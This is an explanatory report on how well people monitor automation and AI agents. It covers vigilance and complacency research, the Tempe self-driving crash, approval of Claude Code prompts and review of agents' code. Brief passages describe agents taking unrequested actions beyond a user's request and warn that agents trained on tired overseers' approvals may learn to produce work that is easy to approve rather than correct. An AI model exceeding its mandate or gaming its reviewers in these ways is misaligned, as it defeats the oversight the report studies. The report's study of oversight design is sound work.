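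*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. The software usually corrected the fault. When it didn't, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Half of the 24 participants had software whose reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, the software alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

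The two groups did not reliably differ in the first ten minutes. In all 11 later periods, people whose software had constant reliability detected fewer of its failures than people whose software alternated in reliability. The alternating group was catching more than 80 percent of failures after the fourth period. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

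The researchers had predicted this from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it, and that each similar encounter strengthens the opinion. People have less chance to form a fixed opinion of software that keeps changing.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was. The failures that people missed when other work competed for their attention were therefore not too hard to see.

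One result doesn't fit the argument that better machines are harder to watch. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people whose software failed twice in ten minutes did about as well as those whose software failed seven times. But each of these groups had only six people. Even the better software missed one fault in eight, so the experiment can't show how well people monitor software that fails once a year.

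The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, although they also had to supervise the gauges. Some of the neglect may therefore have been obedience rather than complacency. The instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, however, since both received the same ones.

### Telling complacency from the vigilance decrement

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. It concerns how people divide their attention among tasks, so it can be present from the first minute. For example, a pilot who ignores a gauge at take-off because the software has worked all year is complacent. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, grows during the watch and can affect even someone who has no other task and never looks away from the gauge.

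A fall in detection over time does not by itself show a vigilance decrement, because complacency can also grow. In the 1992 report, the gap between the groups widened across all four sessions. A break between sessions should restore tired or wandering attention, but it gives people no reason to trust the software less.

A study can separate the two by varying both the automation and the other tasks, and by placing failures early and late. These invented results show how:

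| Condition | Detected in the first ten minutes | Detected in the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No automation, with other tasks | 85% | 80% |
| Automation, with other tasks | 60% | 45% |
| Automation, no other tasks | 85% | 70% |

People in the first two rows have the same tasks, so the 25-point gap at the start suggests complacency. The fall in the third row happens without any competing task, which points to the vigilance decrement. The fall in the second row could have either cause. For a fair comparison, people in every condition should have the same number of faults to catch.

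In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), participants monitored automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both on a simple task and when they had several complex tasks at once. Participants who did a complex monitoring task on its own noticed the failure equally well early and late.

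The decline on the simple task looks like a vigilance decrement, while the decline with several tasks could also include growing complacency. A single failure is more realistic than two every ten minutes, but it gives each person only one chance to succeed, so such a study needs many participants to detect a modest difference.

Rann and Almor point out that if people are moving their attention to where it seems most useful, one task may improve while another gets worse. In their simulated-driving experiments, the decline took a different course on different measures and depended on how fast the signals came, and they concluded that it had several causes. In the flight simulator, people who monitored the gauges better did not steer reliably worse, which is a little surprising if they were giving the gauges more attention. But with so few participants, a small difference in steering would have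 been easy to miss.

An eye tracker can measure how often people check the automation, but someone has to decide how often they should. Each failure on the simulated gauges lasted ten seconds, so a person would have had to check them about every ten seconds to be sure of seeing every failure, which is demanding for someone who is also steering.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They link it to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave none. This bias also matters for people who review AI output.

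### Watching a car drive itself

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether a vigilance decrement occurs when people supervise a self-driving car. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulator watching for hazards the automation might miss. They had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely at junctions from hazardous ones that had stopped with their front end slightly in the driver's lane.

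People monitoring an automated vehicle caught 30 percent fewer hazards by the end of the drive than at the beginning, and their reactions slowed, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. Complacency, which is linked to competition between tasks, is an unlikely cause of the decline because they had no other task to do.

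The simulated drive closely resembled a traditional vigilance test, so the size of the decline may not apply to ordinary driving. Real drivers rarely have to judge one parked car after another by how far it sticks out, and a child running into the road is easier to notice. The slowing of responses seems more general. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultancy, calls it a nearly universal finding that people respond more slowly the longer a car has been driving itself. Passive fatigue, which Chong and Baldwin associate with this kind of driving, could contribute.

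### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a fixed 11.2-mile route with one operator in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the driving system, take over in an emergency and log unusual events on a tablet. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had had at least three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. That night the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and had driven itself without interruption for the last 19.

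The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because a false alarm could cause a violent manoeuvre, Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for the next second and rely on the operator. The software did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

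The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

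Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The company argued that the new tablet had made logging easier. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two operators. Uber's cars also had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones.

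The NTSB ruled out fatigue. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

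The accident is poor evidence of a vigilance decrement, and a shorter monitoring period would probably not have prevented it. The operator had put her phone in place before the car left the garage. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes into the trip, on the same stretch where the crash later happened.

The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The system's record could have encouraged it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the test car had hit something in only two of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents under automation. But one case can't establish that this record led the operator to watch a show, since people also use phones in cars they are driving themselves. The 18 other operators are better evidence that the problem went beyond one person, given how seldom anyone checked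 on the operators.

### When people monitor automation well

People can supervise a machine well when they have no competing task, as the flight simulator experiment showed. They also respond well to a clear warning. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car alerted the same operator that it was switching off its automation, and she took control three seconds later. A warning helps only if the machine can detect its own failure in time.

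Some hazards are obvious even to a driver who has not been following the traffic. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people did visual tasks of various lengths before they saw a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard ahead. However, they only had to press a button, which is easier than choosing whether to brake or swerve, and a driver also has to look up in time.

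Defenders of human monitors can also argue that an imperfect watcher is better than none. If a watcher catches four in ten dangerous failures and the machine itself is unchanged, those four may not become accidents. Crash records understate this benefit because they leave out most of the crashes that operators prevent. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car instead. Without the parked car, the incident might not have appeared in the crash figures.

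The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the machine stays the same when a watcher is added. Designers who count on a watcher may leave out other protection. Uber's software left emergencies to the operator, and the company had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the car drove itself, mainly because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Replacing such a safeguard with a watcher may make the whole system less safe, even if the watcher catches some failures.

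### What the post needs

The watcher needs enough time to act. An employer should measure the time between when a failure becomes visible and when it is too late to respond, then compare it with how long people normally look away. At 44 miles per hour, a car travels about 320 feet during a five-second glance away from the road. The Tempe pedestrian was about 350 feet away when the software first detected her. If a single glance can use up nearly all the available time, the system needs a backup that works without the watcher.

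Monitoring should also be the person's only task. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car to log events and help monitor. This relieves the driver of a competing job, but two people may not catch twice as much as one. Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and each person may rely on the other.

Watchers need regular experience of failures and of doing the task by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system passed tasks between person and machine. Switching helped whether a model or the person's own performance determined the timing. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people took back a task after each ten-minute spell of automation and showed no lasting loss of skill. Longer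 spells might be more harmful. Where a real failure would be dangerous, the employer can stage failures in a simulator or on a closed track.

Someone must check that the person monitoring an automated system is paying attention. Uber's new cameras sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. These cameras would probably have exposed the Tempe operator's phone use much earlier.

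Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, down from ten, with a break after two. That is a large improvement, but two hours is still three times as long as the drive in which Greenlee and colleagues found a steep decline. With two trained people in the car, they could swap seats every 20 or 30 minutes, at a safe stopping place. The person leaving the driver's seat should then rest from monitoring, so the car should not depend on a second person watching during that time.

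## Assigning people to oversee AI systems

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some people approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Others review its finished code or text, or stand by while it works, ready to interrupt.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Having the user stand by is more typical of agents that use a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which lets the user take control of the browser.

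### How the work differs from a classic watch

In these posts, the signal is an action the person should refuse, a defect in the work or a step the person should stop.

| | Clock Test | Approving actions | Reviewing finished work | Standing by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | The clock sets it | The agent asks, then waits | The reviewer sets it | The agent sets it |
| Event rate | 60 a minute | Up to hundreds a day | Low, since each item takes minutes or longer | A continuous stream of steps |
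| Signal probability | About 1 in 150 | Usually low, rarely known | Often higher, rarely known | Usually low, rarely known |
| Signal defined in advance? | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Partly |

Standing by is the oversight role most like a classic watch, because the AI agent keeps working whether or not anyone is looking. Findings about time on task should therefore apply best to this role, especially when someone stands by for an hour with nothing to do.

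Someone who approves an AI agent's actions can look away without missing anything, because the agent waits for an answer. But the right answer is nearly always the same, as in the SART, the key-pressing test. Findings about rare signals and automatic responding therefore probably apply to approvers, though the usual decline in performance over the first half hour may not.

Research on vigilance applies to reviewers mostly by analogy. Anyone watching the clock in a vigilance test can see its hand make a double jump, but a reviewer can read every line of a program attentively and still not recognise the fault.

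### Scrutiny over repeated tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's code from one task to the next. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each did six short tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic test fail in two others, and passed the test despite a silent defect in the remaining two. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

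After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback (10 of 36) and 51 percent after it (18 of 35). Their scrutiny improved with repetition, whereas detection usually declines during a watch. Every participant got feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

People who missed defects had usually done some checking. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they checked beyond the required test, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the defect, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund. In five of those 35, they misread the evidence. They also often overestimated their success, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived.

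A rest break would not have helped someone who never thought to test a refund. One result, however, looks more like complacency. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so it is too early to conclude that one success is enough to restore misplaced trust.

There is less evidence about standing by. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, on websites with "dark patterns", design tricks that manipulate users. According to a summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), oversight helped people avoid the tricks but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. Each person did 16 tasks, so each task was probably short,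 and the experiment can't show how people cope with hours of standing by. The drop in hazard detection during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving is a better guide to that.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this contrast to mean that many users approve prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because an attentive user would also approve almost everything if almost every command were safe. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

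Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of testers refused it. Since the danger was plain, most of the others had probably not read the prompt properly. The testers were working in a test environment, though, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own.

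About 17 percent of testers refused a dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a 50th prompt. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands testers refused, so we can't tell from these figures whether people became more reluctant to refuse or just stopped reading.

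Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of notes on another Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 or more. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says these users step in when something seems unusual. That may be so, but people who no longer approve each step can stop the agent only by interrupting it, and neither figure shows whether they catch more mistakes.

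Some users admit that they don't read the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences, so checking less is sometimes a deliberate choice.

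Reviewers of agents' code also become more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

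Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers write fewer comments when they find fewer faults, so better code would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and several of the agents received updates during those months. A change over months is also not a vigilance decrement, so shorter sessions might not reverse it.

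### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities it requires. An overseer needs steady attention, up-to-date knowledge of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a mistake. Approving one request after another tires people, and agents produce more material than anyone can follow. As agents take over the work, people get less practice at it and lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on what tired people approve, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

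The claim that approvals tire people is plausible, though Anthropic's comparison of early and late prompts supports it only moderately. The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from people who use automation to do their own work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before AI assistance arrived at their centres and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The rate fell by about a fifth, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the drop.

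*Looks Fine to Me* confirms that skill matters. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners. But frequent users of agents did no worse than infrequent users, and results improved during the session. A single session with 36 people can't rule out a slow loss of skill, but it shows that people don't necessarily get worse at overseeing agents by doing it, provided they learn about their mistakes.

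In the last step, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which weak oversight spoils the training of future agents. The concern is reasonable, but they do not show that this has happened.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it.

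### Designing the post

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the overseer's limits, and they don't conclude that oversight is hopeless. Their view is similar to that of researchers who treat good oversight as a design problem.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. To succeed, the overseer must have access to the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and time to intervene. Most failures in *Looks Fine to Me* came at the noticing stage, because people could inspect all the code but did not look for the evidence that mattered.

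Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into several levels. One person might correct individual outputs while others study trends or enforce regulations. The person correcting outputs then doesn't have to catch problems that only appear across many outputs, such as a gradual loss of accuracy. They concede that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that real-time oversight of several interacting agents may not be feasible.

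They tried their framework on four kinds of work, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that overseers who work under such a plan catch more errors.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything themselves, and some ended up bored, tired or feeling useless. In later workshops, the participants designed screens that grouped answers by type or by how certain the AI was. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject button for each answer because it encouraged people to regrade everything.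 The researchers did not measure whether these designs helped anyone find errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to over-reliance, and intervene or override the system. Gan and Gan write that Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

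Neither article deals directly with sustained attention. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, but it sets no limit on time at the screen and requires no breaks or tests of how many errors overseers catch. The EU's airport rules, by contrast, set a 20-minute limit for baggage screeners. Gan and Gan also note that the Act doesn't say how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

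The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for those in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Employers should therefore check which date is in force for their kind of system.

### Remedies and how far they have worked

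Asking people to approve fewer, more important actions did not help in the clearest test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. In another group, an automated check handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. That group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions.

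A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and they may have wanted the help. Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so fewer prompts might still help someone who gets hundreds a day.

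There is better evidence for making approval screens more informative. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions on 80 people, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. People approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests when they saw a bare prompt, but 24 percent when the screen included the user's original instructions and a statement of what the action would do. Approval of safe requests fell only from 92 to 86 percent. Calculated from these rates, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion for refusing fell from 0.75 to 0.19, so people became both better at recognising unsafe requests and more willing to refuse.

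Most of that gain came from showing more information. The statement of consequences did not reliably improve on a plain log of the same facts. The fuller screen also raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33, so 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Unsafe requests are far rarer at work, so people would probably approve a larger share of them there.

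In Anthropic's experiment, an automated first check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and the testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through. In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic sells the product and did not report how often the check blocked safe commands in this experiment, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap between the check and the testers.

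Better checks may also leave people less able to take over when those checks fail. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with an excellent automated check detects 99.3 percent of errors while the check works, but only 21.5 percent when it first breaks down, because the organisation no longer funds routine practice. With a weaker check, the figures are 86.8 and 75 percent. These figures are calculated from assumed costs, not observed. Some professions already require regular practice. US airline pilots, for example, must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

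Sampling means reviewing a random share of an agent's work carefully instead of glancing at all of it. People in Faas's workshops came to favour checking only some answers, though they wanted to choose the important ones. Nobody tested whether this found more errors. A random sample can show how often an agent goes wrong. But someone who reviews 5 percent of its work will catch at most about 5 percent of its errors, so sampling can't protect against a single irreversible action.

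Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring the overseer, by planting known errors or recording how quickly people approve and how often they disagree. They warn that employers could misuse such records and that staff might change their behavior to score well. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting a dangerous request can be safe, because only the text on the screen changed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people improved after feedback, which suggests that telling them what they missed may help. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements in that study reliably showed who would find a defect. Time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

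Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, but they did not test these on people overseeing agents. Evidence from other kinds of monitoring supports breaks and rotation, which make the most sense for someone standing by. A code reviewer probably gains more from knowing what kinds of error to look for and having enough time to look.

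## Calculating what a human monitor adds

An employer can estimate what a human monitor adds from the number of actions the monitor reviews, the share that are faulty, and the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates. The calculation below is for one monitoring post and uses only illustrative figures.

A machine takes one faulty action in every 1,000. A person reviews its actions at 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, and reports any that look wrong. A four-hour shift therefore covers 2,400 actions, of which 2.4 are faulty on average.

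### How many reports are right

A watcher who reports 85 percent of faults and 5 percent of normal actions would catch about 2 faults a shift and raise about 120 false alarms. A watcher who reports less readily, flagging 70 percent of faults and 2 percent of normal actions, would catch about 1.7 and raise about 48.

| Per shift | Looser watcher (85% and 5%) | Stricter watcher (70% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|
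| Faults caught | 2.04 | 1.68 |
| Faults missed | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| False alarms | 120 | 48 |
| Share of reports that are right | 1.7% | 3.4% |

Most reports are wrong in both cases because normal actions outnumber faults by 999 to one. The share of correct reports rises when signals are more common. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. With a single reader, 2,928 women were recalled, and 616 of them (21 percent) had cancer. The false-recall rate was 2.4 percent, close to the stricter watcher's, but cancers were at least six times as common as the machine's faults.

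A watcher who learns that 59 of the last 60 reports were wrong has good reason to become stricter about what to report. The stricter watcher's reports are right twice as often as the looser watcher's, but the stricter watcher also misses twice as many faults.

A watcher who tried only to minimise errors would set a much stricter cutoff for reporting a fault. At the looser watcher's sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.7), that cutoff would produce one false alarm every nine shifts but catch only 11 percent of faults.

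The employer therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra fault caught, and tell the watcher. The stricter watcher raises 72 fewer false alarms a shift and misses 0.36 more faults, which is one extra missed fault for every 200 false alarms avoided. If a missed fault does more than 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, the looser watcher is the better choice. But investigating the looser watcher's reports, at two minutes each, would take another person just over four hours, which is a whole shift.

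### Adding a second watcher

Suppose two people review the same actions, each with a 70 percent hit rate, and a report from either one counts. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91 percent. False alarms nearly double, to about 95 a shift. If the employer acts only when both people report the same action, there is about one false alarm a shift, but the pair catches 49 percent of faults, fewer than one person catches alone.

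Real pairs of monitors are rarely independent. One reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less on a shared task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while people who believed they shared the task with a partner checked 85. Between them, two partners checked 125, which was not reliably more than one person working alone.

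If each partner had checked as many decisions as people did alone, with any overlap left to chance, the pair would have covered about 137 decisions. At 85 checks each, they would have covered about 120, so the shortfall came from checking less, not from checking the same decisions. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many faults they missed.

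*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the task and expected only a team score found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback afterwards, they did about as well as those working alone, and pairs did better than one person. This fits a 1969 study by Klinger, described in the National Academies chapter, in which a companion improved a watcher's performance only if the companion could see how well the watcher was doing.

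People can also come to rely on a machine partner. IFLScience's *Humans turn to social loafing when robots help with tasks* describes a 90-minute inspection task in which people caught fewer defects towards the end, after seeing that a robot had flagged several.

Two people who try equally hard can still miss the same faults. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them the same displays twice. When the letters were clear, people missed the T at random, so missing it once did not make a second miss more likely. When the T was faint, they often missed it both times. The same person searched each time, so the experiment doesn't measure how often two people miss the same fault, but a fault that is hard for one person to see is probably hard for others too.

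In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second radiologist raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. Two readers whose misses were independent would have detected 87 percent. The second reading recovered about 13 percent of the cancers that the first had missed. Some of the remaining cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, and requiring the two readers to agree on a referral could have lost a few more.

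*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, none of which found that two people detected errors better than one. But a second person sometimes helps. In the study of 99,013 mammograms, second readers who did not know the first decision found 82 more cancers, but also recalled 612 more women. In one Army experiment, Bergum and Lehr found that detection stayed high for 90 minutes among pairs who could tell each other about signals, but declined among people working alone.

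How the two people work together probably explains some of the disagreement. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with 198 people in which pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they collaborated. But independent checks are uncommon in practice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that only about 1 percent of nurses' observed double checks of medicines were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew some of what the first had concluded, and these checks did not reliably reduce errors.

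For the invented post, suppose that 15 percent of the faults, half of what each watcher misses, are unrecognisable to both, and that their other misses are independent. The pair then catches 82 percent of faults instead of 91. If each person also catches 25 percent fewer faults because they share the job, the pair catches 73 percent.

| Watchers | Each person's hit rate | Combined hit rate | Faults missed per shift |
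|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Two, independent | 70% | 91% | 0.22 |
| Two, with shared blind spots | 70% | 82% | 0.42 |
| Two, with shared blind spots and less effort | 53% | 73% | 0.66 |

The 15 percent is a guess, but the mammogram figures give a similar answer. If a second watcher caught 13 percent of what the first one missed, the pair would catch 74 percent of faults, even if neither watcher loafed.

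Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. Crews of two or three still beat one person, but larger crews can do worse. In the invented post, if each added colleague lowered everyone's hit rate by 15 percentage points, two independent people would catch 80 percent of faults, three would catch 78 percent and four would catch 68 percent.

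### How long a test takes

The employer has only assumed the 70 percent hit rate so far. The number of faults needed to measure it is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,h(1-h)}{m^2}$$

where $h$ is the expected hit rate, $m$ the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 the value that gives 95 percent confidence. For a hit rate near 70 percent and a margin of 10 percentage points, $n$ is 81. At 2.4 faults a shift, that takes about 34 shifts, and only if someone else later finds every fault that the watcher missed. A margin of 5 points takes about 323 faults, or 135 shifts.

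Finding out whether the watcher gets worse during a shift takes even longer, because only 0.6 faults occur per hour on average. If the share of faults caught fell from 85 percent in the first hour to 70 percent in the last, the employer would need about 120 faults from each of those hours to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Collecting them would take 200 shifts, and the machine may have changed by then.

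Planting faults makes the test practical. With ten planted faults a shift, the employer can collect 81 in nine shifts and knows which ones the watcher missed. Spreading the planted faults over several watchers gives an average for the post but little information about any one person.

### Why planted faults make the watcher look better

Planting ten faults a shift makes faults about five times as common, and people report more readily when signals are common. In an experiment described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 percent of signals when half of the trials contained one, but only 40 percent when one trial in ten did. False alarms were also less common when signals were rare, falling from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

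Those averages suggest that people raised their criterion a little over half as far as someone trying to minimise errors would have. If the hypothetical watcher adjusted to the same degree, a catch rate of 70 percent during the test would fall to about 57 percent once faults were no longer planted. This estimate is rough because signals were far more frequent in the experiment than they are at the post, but it shows how large the error could be.

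Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planting as an alternative to a second reader. In one protocol, two people searched every image for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4 percent of images. In the other, only one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to show extra images that always contained a tumour. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting increased both hits and false alarms, while sensitivity stayed about the same.

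An employer could therefore keep planting faults after the test ends, to measure the hit rate under everyday working conditions. The measured rate may still be too high if the planted faults are easier to recognise than real ones, as some fake weapons in airport X-ray images were. Planted faults also leave out any kinds of failure that nobody anticipated.

### Deciding whether the monitor is enough

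The employer should decide how many missed faults are tolerable before seeing the test results. Suppose the post runs for 250 shifts a year, so the machine makes 600 faults, and the employer can tolerate missing 50 of them. The watchers then need a hit rate of at least 92 percent.

One watcher who catches 70 percent of faults stops 420 a year and misses 180. That may well justify the salary, but the looser watcher misses only 90. A pair with shared blind spots misses about 106, and a fully independent pair misses 54. Every arrangement in this example exceeds the limit on missed faults.

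A stricter limit would also be hard to verify. If the employer could tolerate only six missed faults a year, the watchers would need a hit rate of 99 percent. To show that rate with 95 percent confidence, they would have to catch about 300 planted faults in a row.

When the expected number of missed faults is too high, the employer has several options:

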